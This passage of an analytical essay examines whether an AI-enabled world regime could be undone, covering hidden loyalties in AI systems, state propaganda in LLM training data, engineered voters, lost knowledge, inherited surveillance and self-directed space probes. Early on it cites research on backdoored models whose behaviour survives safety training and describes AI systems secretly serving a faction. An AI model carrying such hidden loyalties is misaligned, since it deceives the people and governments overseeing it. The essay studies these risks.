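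When the regime falls, the systems still running may begin to drift, because most of these precautions need someone to carry them out, but the snapshot won't change. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive small enough to hide in a pocket, so a successor government could never be sure it had found every copy. But a stored copy does nothing until somebody runs it on a large number of computers. For many years, a government could therefore reduce the danger by monitoring large groups of computers.

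Hidden loyalties are harder to deal with. A system's makers, or a single insider, may have designed it to serve one person or faction in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only in particular circumstances, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. The successors would probably want AI help to build new systems and inspect old ones. If that AI came from the regime, it could pass its hidden loyalties on to the new systems. Building new systems without help from the old ones would be safest, but it would be slow and expensive, and most of the text available to train them might still be the regime's.

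### State media in today's language models

This last problem already exists on a small scale. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced text from China's propaganda authorities into a public collection of training data by looking for long overlaps with news articles scripted by the government or distributed by an official app. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

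To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues further trained an open model, Llama 2, on scripted articles. After only 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 articles answered that China is a democratic country. Training on other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable to the government, but less strongly. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for Good Authority, the same researchers advise caution about this experiment because models are more easily influenced by what they have learned most recently.

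Waight and colleagues couldn't examine the training data of commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers about China without knowing which language each came from. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. The researchers then looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. The less free a country's press, the more answers in its language favoured its rulers compared with answers in English. *Good Authority* shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5.

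None of these studies alone proves that state media is the cause. Text in a country's own language may be more favorable to its government for other reasons, such as patriotism. But patriotism wouldn't easily explain why scripted articles had more effect in training than other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates. State media is probably the cause, though the size of its effect on commercial models is unknown.

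Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted web pages from state media outlets, which range from public broadcasters such as the BBC to outlets that a government controls. In English web data, the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Part of the increase comes from applying the 2025 classification to every year, which counts the American government's foreign broadcasters as controlled. With the 2022 classification, the share still rose from 33% to 82%. The sharp rise near the end of the period happened mostly because independent outlets stopped letting companies collect their pages. All state media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of Uyghur pages.

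Censors can also put pressure on developers directly. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before releasing certain public services. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports how nine models from 2023 and 2025 answered 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others less than 3%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. The country a model came from made more difference than the language of the question. The Chinese models refused much less often on less sensitive topics, which suggests that regulation was the cause, though Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved it.

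After a regime falls, its successors can repeal the rules on developers in a day, but the regime's text will remain. Developers can filter it, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes for Russian state propaganda. But only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched came from known government or news sites, because other people had copied the wording elsewhere. Blocking official outlets would therefore miss most of it. Filtering also requires some idea of what an uncensored account looks like. *TildeOpen LLM*'s developers could compare Russian sources with everyone else's, but after 60 years of world rule, as in the worked case, nearly every document from those decades would have come from inside the regime.

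Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had set out to influence the models. A regime that deliberately tried would presumably influence them more.

### Could the change be undone?

One argument against permanence is that any technology able to install a preference could also remove it. This is mostly right for machines. Engineers can retrain a system, or switch it off and build another, though hidden loyalties would make it hard to know when they had finished. But a person who has been made to want to keep a preference will refuse to have it removed. A person designed with certain values has no earlier ones to restore, so a successor government could only give her new ones. The tools might make reversal possible without making it likely, and whether a government may use them on people who refuse is a separate question.

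The argument is stronger over several generations. Some designed people would lack a perfectly self-protecting preference and could have ordinary children. If 2% of designed people did so in each generation, only 13% of the original difference would remain after 100 generations. A regime that wanted its values to last a million years would need almost no exceptions.

Critics can also point out that heritable traits explain only part of political attitudes. This is a good reason to doubt that embryo selection could produce a loyal population, especially given today's weak genetic scores. The objection is weaker against gene editing, because heritability describes existing differences between people and editing could go beyond them. It doesn't apply to the design of AI systems, which don't inherit their attitudes through genes.

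Perhaps the most appealing argument is that followers have no one to be loyal to once their ruler is gone. Sometimes the ruler can even release them himself. When Japan's emperor announced the surrender on the radio in August 1945, most of his forces laid down their weapons. But Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant in the Philippines, dismissed the news as an enemy trick and kept fighting until 1974. He stopped only when his former commanding officer came and formally relieved him of duty.

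Supporters can also keep a dead ruler's name and change what it stands for. Juan Perón nationalised Argentina's railways and telephones. He died in 1974, and fifteen years later his party won the presidency under Carlos Menem, who privatised both. This kind of loyalty might do little lasting damage, because anyone who took control of the party could redirect that loyalty.

However, designers who expected the ruler to die could attach the loyalty to his doctrine, his office, or an AI system that claimed to speak for him. The argument is therefore strongest when the ruler was vain and wanted people to love only him. It also applies better to people than to AI systems with a precise goal, which might keep pursuing the dead man's wishes without new instructions.

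### The engineered electorate

An election, the most obvious way to restore self-government, could return the regime to power if the regime had made most voters want it back.

The danger may not show up in the first vote. Suppose that in the worked case the regime designed every child born from its twentieth year onwards, births were constant, everyone lived to 80 and people could vote at 18. When the regime fell, the designed people would be under 40 and would make up about 35% of voters. Even if nobody designed any more children, they would make up half of voters after nine years and about 65% after 18, and would keep their majority until about 49 years after the fall. If they chose the same preferences for their own children, people with those preferences might remain a majority indefinitely.

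The successors could therefore win a free election, write a democratic constitution, and ten years later lose power under its rules to the regime they had replaced. The voters who restored it would be sincere and under no threat. An observer who looked only at the vote count would have to call the result fair.

Voters can return a former ruling party to power without restoring its dictatorship. In 1994, Hungarians gave a majority in parliament to the Socialists, the heirs of the old ruling communist party, who governed within the constitution and left office after losing the next election. But the party had changed by then, and its voters had mostly wanted better living standards rather than the old dictatorship. They could also change their minds, and enough of them did four years later. If the fallen regime had designed its voters' values, a successor government couldn't count on those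 voters to want something other than the old dictatorship, or to be able to change their minds.

Taking the vote away from them would be unjust, since they didn't choose their preferences and had committed no crime. The new government would also rule most of its people without their consent, as the old one did. Banning a movement doesn't reliably end people's loyalty to it, either. Argentina's military overthrew Perón in 1955 and kept him out of elections for most of the next 18 years. When he could run again in 1973, he won about 62% of the vote.

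It would be hard even to decide whom to exclude. If the regime's records survived, they might show which children it had designed, but some of those people would have turned out to value freedom. A test of opinions would catch people who had come to admire the regime on their own, and punish them for what they thought. Everyone else's values came from parents and teachers they didn't choose, so the regime's successors would have to explain why a designed preference should disqualify a voter when an inherited religion doesn't.

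AI systems would make the problem worse if they had the vote. A faction with one loyal system and enough computers could copy it to create a million more voters before the next election. A successor government could reasonably refuse to count copies as separate citizens, but if the systems had experiences and interests, it would need another way to represent them.

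## Lost knowledge, broken institutions and inherited machinery

Even if most people want free government back when the regime falls, someone has to know how to run it. The successors will also need doctors, engineers and judges, and will have to start with whatever records, offices and machines the regime left. How much knowledge they can recover depends on what kind was lost.

| Kind of knowledge | How a regime destroys it | What allows recovery |
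|---|---|---|
| Recorded in books or files | Destroying or altering every copy | One good copy and someone who can read it |
| Held only by people who practise a skill | Killing or dismissing them, or letting them die without apprentices | Surviving experts with time to teach |
| Never recorded, because the regime banned the inquiry | Punishing anyone who investigates | Doing the research late, or reading outsiders who did it |

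### Recorded knowledge

Suppose each copy of a banned book has an independent 1% chance of escaping destruction by the police. If a book had 10 copies, the chance that at least one survives is about 10%. With 100 copies the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is above 99.99%. Printing therefore protected ordinary books fairly well, even against determined censors. A rare manuscript or a file that exists only on a government server has much less protection.

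A surviving copy is also useful only if someone can read it. In 1562, the Franciscan friar Diego de Landa burned the Maya books he had found in Yucatán, and only four Maya books survive today. Eventually nobody could read the script. Scholars began to decipher it properly in the 1950s, almost four centuries after the burning, helped by the fact that millions of people still spoke Mayan languages. They can recover only what those four books and the surviving inscriptions contain.

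### Skills that nobody wrote down

Written instructions often leave out something essential because the writer doesn't know it matters. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None got one working from published descriptions alone, and all that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

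The United States later had similar trouble with its own records. Its weapons plants made a classified material, code-named Fogbank, until 1989. When engineers tried to make more in the 2000s, the new material didn't work properly. They eventually found that the original process had depended on an impurity whose importance nobody had noticed.

German universities offer a rare chance to compare the loss of people with the loss of buildings. The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically suspect scientists in 1933, and Allied bombs later wrecked many university buildings. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing depended on how well a department's research was going, so *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) could compare departments that had lost a lot with departments that had lost little.

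When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output soon fell by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments usually differ), while losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05. The bombed departments had caught up by 1961, but departments that had lost scientists were still producing less in 1980, nearly half a century after the dismissals.

One reason is that good scientists attract other good scientists, so a department that lost its stars went on making weaker appointments. Teaching probably matters too. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used the expulsion of mathematics professors to estimate how much doctoral students gain from better teachers. When a university's professors were one standard deviation better, its students were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors.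 Established colleagues seem to have suffered less. Waldinger (2012) found no evidence that the scientists who stayed became less productive after losing good colleagues in their own department.

Waldinger compares departments with each other, so his results may overstate Germany's lasting loss. A chemist who turned down a weakened department may have gone to another German one. The loss to humanity was smaller still, since many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger estimated in 2014 that American patenting rose by 31% in the fields of Jewish chemists who had fled Germany. Scientists dismissed by a world government would have no other country to go to.

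### Banned teaching and banned research

In 1966, at the start of the Cultural Revolution, China stopped admitting students to its universities. Enrollment fell from about 674,000 in 1965 to about 48,000 in 1970. When the universities began to reopen, they chose students largely for their politics and class background. The national entrance examination returned only in December 1977, when 5.7 million people competed for about 270,000 places.

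By 1978, about a year after the university entrance examination returned, China had more university students than in 1965. Advanced training took longer to recover, and China awarded its first home-grown doctorates under the new system in 1983. The gap between generations lasted even longer, because people who should have studied between 1966 and 1977 would have been the senior professors of the 1990s and 2000s, and most would have retired only in the 2010s.

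The quick part of the recovery was possible because many of the old teachers could still teach and China could send students abroad. A professor who was 45 when the universities closed was only 56 when the examination came back. The first group of about 50 students left for the United States in December 1978, and over the next decade a programme organised by the physicist T. D. Lee placed more than 900 Chinese students in American graduate schools.

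Soviet genetics shows what happens when a state forbids a line of inquiry. In August 1948, Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the existence of genes, got the Soviet agricultural academy to condemn genetics, with Stalin's approval. Universities stopped teaching it, and many geneticists lost their posts. The country's leading plant geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, had died in prison in 1943. Lysenko kept much of his influence until Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964.

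The organisations then re-formed in about two years. In 1966, the Academy of Sciences opened a new genetics institute under Nikolai Dubinin, who was 59 and had been 41 at the time of the ban. Other geneticists had continued working inside physics institutes, where the prestige of the nuclear programme gave them some protection.

The science itself took much longer to recover. During the ban, researchers elsewhere had discovered the structure of DNA and worked out most of the genetic code. Historians generally think Soviet molecular biology was still behind in the 1980s, although bureaucracy and a lack of money were also to blame by then. But Soviet geneticists could learn the genetic code from foreign journals instead of having to work it out themselves.

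Both bans were also much shorter than a working life. A 17-year ban interrupts a career, but the 60-year ban in the worked case outlasts nearly everyone who could restart the subject from memory.

### Why courts recover more slowly than ministries

Ministries are the easiest part of a state to rebuild because their staff follow instructions. A new government can appoint a minister, keep most of the clerks and give them different orders. It can even redraw administrative boundaries. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reports that five federal states replaced East Germany's 15 administrative districts immediately after reunification, with hardly any opposition. Few people had felt attached to the districts.

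The drawback of keeping the clerks is that they worked for the old regime. In 1957, 77% of senior officials in West Germany's justice ministry were former members of the Nazi party. If AI systems had done the clerical work, the successors might inherit software instead of clerks, and they would have to check whether it still served the old regime.

A court protects people only if they expect the judge to rule against the government when the law requires it, and expect the government to obey. No government can create these expectations by decree. People form them only by watching what happens, and cases in which a government loses something it badly wants are infrequent. Convincing the public may take longer than training new judges, which itself takes years.

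A democracy needs at least two parties that can win an election and will accept losing one, and nobody can be sure of this until a governing party has lost and left office. With elections every four years, that takes at least four years after the first free vote, and usually longer. Trade unions, charities and sports clubs need people who will hand money to a treasurer they barely know. A new government can legalise all of these organisations quickly, but people who have spent their lives avoiding strangers may not join them.

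### Stasi informers and later trust

East Germany provides the best evidence on how surveillance affects that willingness. Its secret police, the Stasi, relied on unofficial informers, who made up about 1% of the population in the 1980s. They kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

The Stasi didn't place its informers at random, so simply comparing places with many and few informers would be misleading. Lichter and colleagues looked for differences in informer numbers that had little to do with the places themselves. Each district's Stasi office decided how heavily to spy on its territory, while the central government in Berlin made the laws and policies for all districts. Neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could therefore be similar but have quite different numbers of informers.

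The researchers compared such pairs. They used only the part of a county's informer density that could be predicted from the average for the rest of its district, so that the county's own peculiarities would not drive the result. They took later outcomes from the German Socio-Economic Panel and classified people by where they lived in 1989, even if they had since moved.

They report the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in informer density, which is more than a third of the average density:

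| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Political interest | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of being self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |

The loss of income is about what 0.6 fewer years of schooling would cause, and Lichter and colleagues think lower education explains much of it. Political interest was lower right after reunification, while the effects on income and unemployment became clear only in the mid-1990s. Turnout was already lower in the 1990 elections, before people could read their own files, so the shock of learning who had informed on them can't be the whole explanation.

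Several checks support the result. Differences between the paired counties in turnout, unemployment and self-employment in the 1920s and 1930s did not match the later differences in spying. The result also changed little after allowing for political arrests or for how many local leaders belonged to the ruling party.

However, the result depends heavily on the study's design. Across all the counties in the survey, people who had lived among more informers were slightly more trusting, and the relationship turned negative only when the researchers compared neighbours across district borders. For three of the eight outcomes, the simple correlation had the opposite sign to the final estimate. Lichter and colleagues suggest that the Stasi sent more informers to places with a livelier civic life, which would explain the reversal, but a sceptic could reasonably want evidence from a second country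 before believing it. The study also had only 14 usable districts, and the effect on self-employment is no longer clearly significant under the tests that correct most strictly for that small number.

The effects also seem to fade. The effect on turnout was smaller by 2009, and most effects were smaller among people born in 1974 or later, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime. But the economic effects were still detectable in the late 2000s, almost twenty years after the Stasi was gone.

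The study compares East German counties that had more spying with those that had less. Because every county had informers, it can't measure what the Stasi did to the country as a whole. If merely knowing that informers existed made everyone equally wary, the estimates would not include that harm.

### Surveillance systems that change hands

When the East German state collapsed, a new ruler who wanted the Stasi's network could have taken its files, but would have had to persuade roughly 160,000 informers to keep reporting. Anyone with the passwords and a few technicians can run a system of cameras, databases and software without that cooperation.

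In August 2021, the Taliban took control of much of what remained of the identity and payroll systems that foreign governments and international institutions had spent years helping to build in Afghanistan. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* examined six of these systems. Depending on the system, they held iris scans, fingerprints, home addresses, and the names of relatives. One American database held records of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan, and the Taliban reportedly captured some of the handheld scanners that fed it. Each scanner could store several thousand profiles, including which American agency a person had worked for.

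A former military commander told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban detained him for 12 days that November and scanned his fingers and irises with one of these devices. His captors told him they would kill him if the scan confirmed he had been in the military. It found no match, and they released him. A judge who had worked on domestic violence cases said the Taliban had come looking for her at her mother's house, an address she believed was recorded only in the Supreme Court's payroll system.

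It is less clear how many of the databases the Taliban could use. A former official told a journalist they had access to the army and police payroll. A former government adviser said ministry staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell, and that they believed the Americans had removed the servers. Much of the other evidence comes from interviews with frightened people who were inferring how someone had found them. Some Afghans had seen the danger years earlier. One deputy commander registered for his identity card as a farmer, and five of the judges interviewed had left out their profession.

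The Taliban had been the enemy of the government that collected the data. Bangladesh's experience suggests that even a more liberal successor may rename such systems rather than scrap them. Its prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled in August 2024 after a mass uprising. Channel i Online reported that a study by the non-profit Tech Global Institute found that the country had spent over $190 million on surveillance and spyware between 2015 and 2025, and that the state's ability to eavesdrop was still intact.

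In December 2025, the interim government approved an ordinance to dissolve the main monitoring agency and forbid internet shutdowns under any circumstances, according to The Financial Express' *Internet shutdowns ruled out as NTMC dissolved*. But MEA Tech Watch's *Oversight Without Independence?* points out that a new centre inside the home ministry would effectively inherit the old agency's intelligence work. A three-member council would oversee requests to intercept communications, which is an improvement on paper. Freedom House reports that after the uprising, security forces arbitrarily arrested hundreds of people for real or suspected support of Hasina's party and detained others over their social media activity.

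Syria is at an earlier stage. Bashar al-Assad's intelligence services had acquired a phone-tracking system called Rashida, and documents published by the Syrian investigative outlet SIRAJ record that "Chinese friends" supervised a training course on it in 2023. The documents concern Assad's services and don't show whether the present government uses the system. But when Assad fell in December 2024, a man in Damascus took a hammer to an intelligence booth near his office, and he told The Irish Times (*Inside Assad's surveillance state*, 2025) that he regretted not destroying a second booth, which the new security forces had since moved into.

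*Syrian transitional government security forces*, a report by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), describes security units carrying out raids and arrests targeting people with alleged ties to the old regime. It also cites Amnesty International on warrantless arrests of members of the Alawite minority. But the UK government's *Country policy and information note* (2026) finds that Syrians have much more room to criticise their rulers than under Assad, though they remain unsure where the limits are.

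In both countries, the new authorities pursued supporters of the old ones. Some of those supporters were probably dangerous. Inherited surveillance is hard to give up because a new government has real enemies in its first years, and dismantling the best means of watching them looks reckless. By the time the danger has passed, officials are used to the system.

The long-run risk from an inherited system depends on how likely each new government is to dismantle it. Suppose, for illustration, that each new government has a 20% chance of dismantling the system and a 5% chance of using it to end free elections, and otherwise passes it on. The chance that some government eventually uses it to end free elections is then 5 ÷ (5 + 20), or 20%. If the chance of dismantling it is only 5%, the risk rises to 50%.

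### Design features that help the next ruler

Sania and colleagues traced six AI systems and found that only one, a tool Amsterdam had built to detect welfare fraud, had been formally dismantled. Another, an Israeli military targeting system called Lavender, is allegedly no longer in use. The other four were still expanding. Amsterdam had tested its tool publicly, and officials could point to figures showing that it performed worse than the method it was meant to replace. Most surveillance systems have no such published test, so a successor who wants to shut one down has less evidence to justify doing so.

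Pooled data makes a system useful for purposes its designers never announced. Moscow introduced a face-recognition system called Sfera as a convenient way to pay for the metro. It drew on databases from public services and local administration, and by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. They also preemptively arrested past protesters ahead of big holidays. The system's use changed under the same government. Sania and colleagues advise developers to assume that governments will repurpose such systems.

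Safeguards that depend on staff are the least likely to survive a change of ruler. American police who search a commercial network of licence-plate cameras must record a reason, but investigations found that many entries were too vague to audit. Investigative reports on Lavender, an Israeli military targeting system, say that analysts spent about 20 seconds checking each target. Careless staff can weaken a safeguard even under the government that created it, and a new ruler can ignore it entirely. A technical limit, such as automatic deletion after a month, at least forces the new ruler to find an engineer who will remove it.

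Scattered systems aren't necessarily safer, because they can be harder to shut down. Thousands of neighbourhoods, businesses and police forces use the licence-plate network, so no single official can switch it off or easily abuse all of it. Repression also doesn't need very capable AI. The platform that China uses in Xinjiang collects data with advanced cameras but reportedly uses fairly simple rules to select people for detention, so a successor wouldn't need brilliant engineers to keep something like it running.

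### What a world regime removes

West Germany gave East Germans more than a free country to join. It had kept the books that the East had banned, and its television showed most East Germans how people argued with a government in public. After reunification it supplied money, judges and tens of thousands of officials. The parties came from West Germany too. In the free election of March 1990, allies of West Germany's governing party won easily, while Alliance 90, founded by dissidents, received 2.9% of the vote.

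Even brief contact with outsiders may make people more likely to protest years later. In 1945, Western troops occupied some towns in what became East Germany, then handed them to the Soviet army within a few months. *A Glimpse of Freedom* (2021) estimates that these towns were about 15 percentage points more likely to see protests in the uprising of 1953, a large difference when only about 22% of towns in the sample did. The study is fairly convincing because it compares places close to the line where the armies happened to meet. The reason for the difference is less clear. The Western soldiers may have set a good example, or the Soviet soldiers may have frightened people in the other towns more.

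Isolation also slows science. Waldinger, Alessandro Iaria and Carlo Schwarz have studied how the First World War and the boycott that followed cut scientists off from colleagues in enemy countries. Scientists who had relied most on foreign research published less in leading journals afterwards. In *Science is always best when international collaboration is involved*, an LMU interview about the war in Ukraine, Waldinger warned that boycotting Russian scientists could slow scientific progress as a whole for a long time.

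Without an outside world to learn from, a society could take much longer to recover lost ground. Suppose the regime freezes a field for 60 years. If its successors then advance at the pace of the comparison course, they stay 60 years behind. If they advance *s* times as fast, they catch up in 60 ÷ (*s* − 1) years, which is 600 years at 1.1 times the pace, 60 years at twice the pace and under 7 years at ten times. Real countries have caught up quickly mostly by copying others. Soviet geneticists, for example, could read in a few years what others had taken 17 years to discover. The survivors of a world regime would have nobody to copy. They might still catch up if the field has limits, since the comparison course would eventually have run out of things to discover, but until then they would be behind.

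With no outside world to help them, survivors would find the nearest substitute in records of the past. They could use a library sealed before the takeover to learn what people once knew and how courts once worked, but it couldn't supply experienced judges or let them watch working institutions make and correct mistakes. If the regime had ruled some regions more loosely, old skills might also have survived there, and people from those regions could give the rest of the world a little of the help that West Germany gave the East in rebuilding its institutions.

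### Cheap copies and capable AI

Most of these historical losses happened when copying was expensive and only people could teach. Today the text of the English Wikipedia fits on a phone, and anyone can download a language model that can explain at least some of nearly every academic subject in dozens of languages. Researchers can film a surgeon's hands as well as publish her instructions. A regime that wanted to erase a subject would have to find millions of small devices, and a generation that had never met an expert could learn the subject from one surviving model. AI that could do research might also rediscover much of what was lost.

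This is mostly right for ordinary recorded knowledge, and it makes a repeat of the Maya case unlikely. Even decay is a smaller problem than it seems when there are many copies. If people hid 1,000 drives and 5% of the remaining working drives failed each year, about 46 would still work after 60 years. If they hid only 10, there would be about a 38% chance that at least one still worked, though secretly making new copies would improve those odds.

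Having many copies of a text doesn't protect it if the copies aren't independent. In 2009, Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' reading devices because the seller had no right to publish it. If people read everything through a few companies' servers, a thousand copies may be as easy to destroy as one. A regime that controls every device could search them all at once, which police looking for paper books could not do.

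A ruler with AI could also leave the copies alone and add a mass of forgeries. If the successors found a thousand versions of the same history, each consistent and well written, having the true one among them might not help much. A partial defence is to compute a hash of the original file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. A survivor can then test a copy if he has the original hash from a source the regime couldn't alter, such as a page printed before the takeover.

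AI might let the successors do 60 years of human research in six, but this makes up for less of the delay than it seems to, because a world without the regime would also have had capable AI and moved just as quickly. Some experiments are also slow for anyone, such as a study of how childhood treatment affects people at 50, which takes about 50 years.

AI could cause skills to disappear even without a ban. If machines did all the surgery for 60 years, nobody would train as a surgeon, and eventually no human surgeons would remain. Nobody would notice the loss unless the machines stopped working.

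Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may help both to control dangerous AI and to recover from a catastrophe. A regime that captures them therefore removes some of the means of recovery as well as the means of prevention. An AI system might draft an excellent constitution for the regime's successors, but they couldn't rely on it until a government had lost a case in court and obeyed the ruling.

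## Settlements and claims in space

A regime's successors may be unable to reach machines it has already sent toward other stars, unlike the files, cameras and offices it leaves on Earth. In the worked case, the invented regime launches its first probes in its tenth year at 0.8 of light speed, and they are 40 light years away when it falls 50 years later. The probes can operate without the government that launched them. If they reach empty star systems before anyone else does, and if settled systems are easy to defend, a regime that lasted 60 years could decide who holds a large part of the galaxy for as long as anyone lives there.

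States have kept conquered land after the rulers who seized it fell. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that Russia's territory grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and that the modern Russian state is still powerful largely because of that territory. Russia kept Siberia after the tsars fell in 1917 and after the communists fell in 1991. The comparison with space is imperfect, because Moscow could send officials to Siberia by train, while a successor government might have no way to control what the regime's probes had taken and might not learn what they were doing until decades later.

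### What a launch requires

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked how hard it would be for humans to send self-copying machines to every galaxy within reach. They were mainly interested in aliens, because if the job is easy for us, it is odd that nobody has already done it and reached us. They concluded that it would be fairly easy, given two large assumptions: that people will eventually be able to do anything that already happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task. An acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak, so they assumed that a 30-gram payload, including an AI and small mechanical arms, could land on an asteroid and start building.

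The launcher can stay at home, but each probe has to carry whatever slows it down at the other end, and accelerating that extra mass takes most of the energy. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that stopping 30 grams from 0.8 of light speed with a fusion rocket requires a probe of about 15 tonnes, nearly all of it fuel. Getting one up to speed takes 9 × 10²⁰ joules, or about a year and a half of the world's present energy use. They assume two probes for each of 762 million galaxies, in case dust destroys one. Even after energy losses, solar collectors surrounding the sun could supply enough energy for all of them in six hours. That time depends heavily on the tiny payload, and would rise to 11,400 years with a payload of 500 tonnes, which they treat as the upper limit.

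Later writers quote even smaller figures. Forethought estimates that sending probes to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it would take minutes or hours of the sun's output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of light speed would take less than a minute of that output. This figure is a minimum because it covers only the probes' kinetic energy. Armstrong and Sandberg's one-kilogram design has no rocket for stopping and relies on the expansion of the universe to slow it down, which works only for very distant galaxies, so a probe sent to a nearby star would need brakes.

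The collectors also take time to build. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest dismantling Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels and using the power from each batch of collectors to mine material for the next. On their assumptions, this would take 31 years, with most of the planet's mass removed in the last four.

The worked case's first launch comes long before that, though a first launch doesn't need the whole swarm. If half the launcher's energy reached the probe, sending one 15-tonne probe a year would take about three times the power humanity uses today. Collectors covering a square about 140 kilometres on each side could provide it at Mercury's distance from the sun. Managing this within ten years would be extraordinary, but a regime that did so could then send far more probes in its last decades than in its first.

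Armstrong and Sandberg think their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency are their weakest. At 0.8 of light speed, a grain about a fiftieth of a millimetre across hits with the energy of a hand grenade, the largest impact they assume a probe can survive. Dust is also much thicker inside a galaxy than between galaxies. They concede that launching at the whole universe directly from our sun may not be feasible, and that the probes might first need staging points outside the worst of the dust. Probes aimed at nearby stars can't avoid the dust, so the regime's probes would probably need shields, which would add weight.

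### Chasing the probes

In the worked case, the successor government launches its probes 50 years after the regime's first ones, which travel at 0.8 of light speed and are by then 40 light years away. The successor's probes can catch up only if they are faster. At 0.9 of light speed, they gain a tenth of a light year every year, so they close the gap after 400 years, when both are 360 light years from Earth.

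| Speed of the pursuer, as a share of light speed | Years from the fall until it draws level | Distance from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | never | – |
| 0.81 | 4,000 | 3,240 light years |
| 0.85 | 800 | 680 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 360 |
| 0.99 | 211 | 208 |
| 1 (a radio signal) | 200 | 200 |

The successor doesn't have to catch the regime's probes if it only wants to reach other stars first. With probes at 0.9 of light speed, it would be first to every star more than 360 light years away. The regime's 50-year lead would then secure only the closer stars. There are about half a million of these, or about 0.0002% of the roughly 250 billion in the Milky Way. If both sides' probes flew at the same speed, the regime would be first to every star it had targeted in its first year of launches, so even a small speed advantage for the successor would cancel nearly all the benefit of that lead.

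The extra speed makes stopping harder. By Armstrong and Sandberg's rocket formula, a fusion probe that can stop from 0.9 of light speed weighs about 1,150 tonnes, 84 times as much as one with the same payload that can stop from 0.8, and needs more than 160 times the energy. With an antimatter rocket, the mass would only about double. A magnetic sail, which slows a probe by dragging against the galaxy's magnetic field, might avoid most of the problem. The successors would therefore need better braking more than extra power.

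The figure of 360 light years also depends on the regime's machines never improving. Suppose a probe launched in the tenth year reaches the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, in the fifteenth. If it can build up industry there in 31 years, as Armstrong and Sandberg imagine at Mercury, it can launch its own probes in about year 47. If the regime has radioed it a design for 0.9 of light speed by then, these second-generation probes will beat the successor's to every other star, including those on the far side of Earth. A successor that wanted to get there first would have to worry about the regime's nearest outposts at least as much as its most distant probes.

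Destroying a probe in flight would take fewer resources than overtaking it and stopping at its target, because the interceptor wouldn't have to slow down. But the interceptor would have to find a small, dark object in an enormous volume of space. Launch records would help, if the regime had kept them and nobody had destroyed them before it fell.

Loyalists who left as the regime was falling would be even harder to find. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how a group fleeing oppression could escape a dominant power by leaving so fast that nobody could catch it after working out which way it went. Fleeing oppressors could use the same method. Armstrong and Sandberg also suggest that a government determined to prevent escapes might first fill most of the reachable universe with "police probes". A tyrant with no interest in other worlds could therefore still send machines to keep his subjects from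 reaching them, and those machines might still be on guard long after his regime fell.

### Orders by radio

The regime's successors might need only a radio signal to reach its probes, since a signal travels faster than any probe could. In Forethought's scenario, the probes would build an array of radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. A regime would have good reason to want this, since its designs and plans would keep improving after the launch, but its successors could also send instructions to the array.

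In the worked case, the earliest probe lands at any target less than 200 light years away before a message sent on the day the regime falls can arrive. By the time the message arrives, the machines have had 40 years to build at a target 40 light years away, and 25 years at one 100 light years away.

Changing who controls a spacecraft can be surprisingly easy. In 2014, a private group in the United States contacted ISEE-3, a NASA probe launched in 1978, and fired its thrusters. NASA had given permission, but the spacecraft had no means of verifying it. The group needed a large radio dish, suitable equipment and the old commands, some of which it had to reconstruct from documents.

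A tyrant would presumably take more care to authenticate orders, usually with a digital signature. The sender uses a secret key to compute a string of numbers from each message, and the receiver checks the string with a matching public key, which can't be used to produce one. A probe could then ignore every message without a valid signature, however powerful the transmitter. The regime might give the secret key to the ruler alone, or divide it among five officials so that any three could sign.

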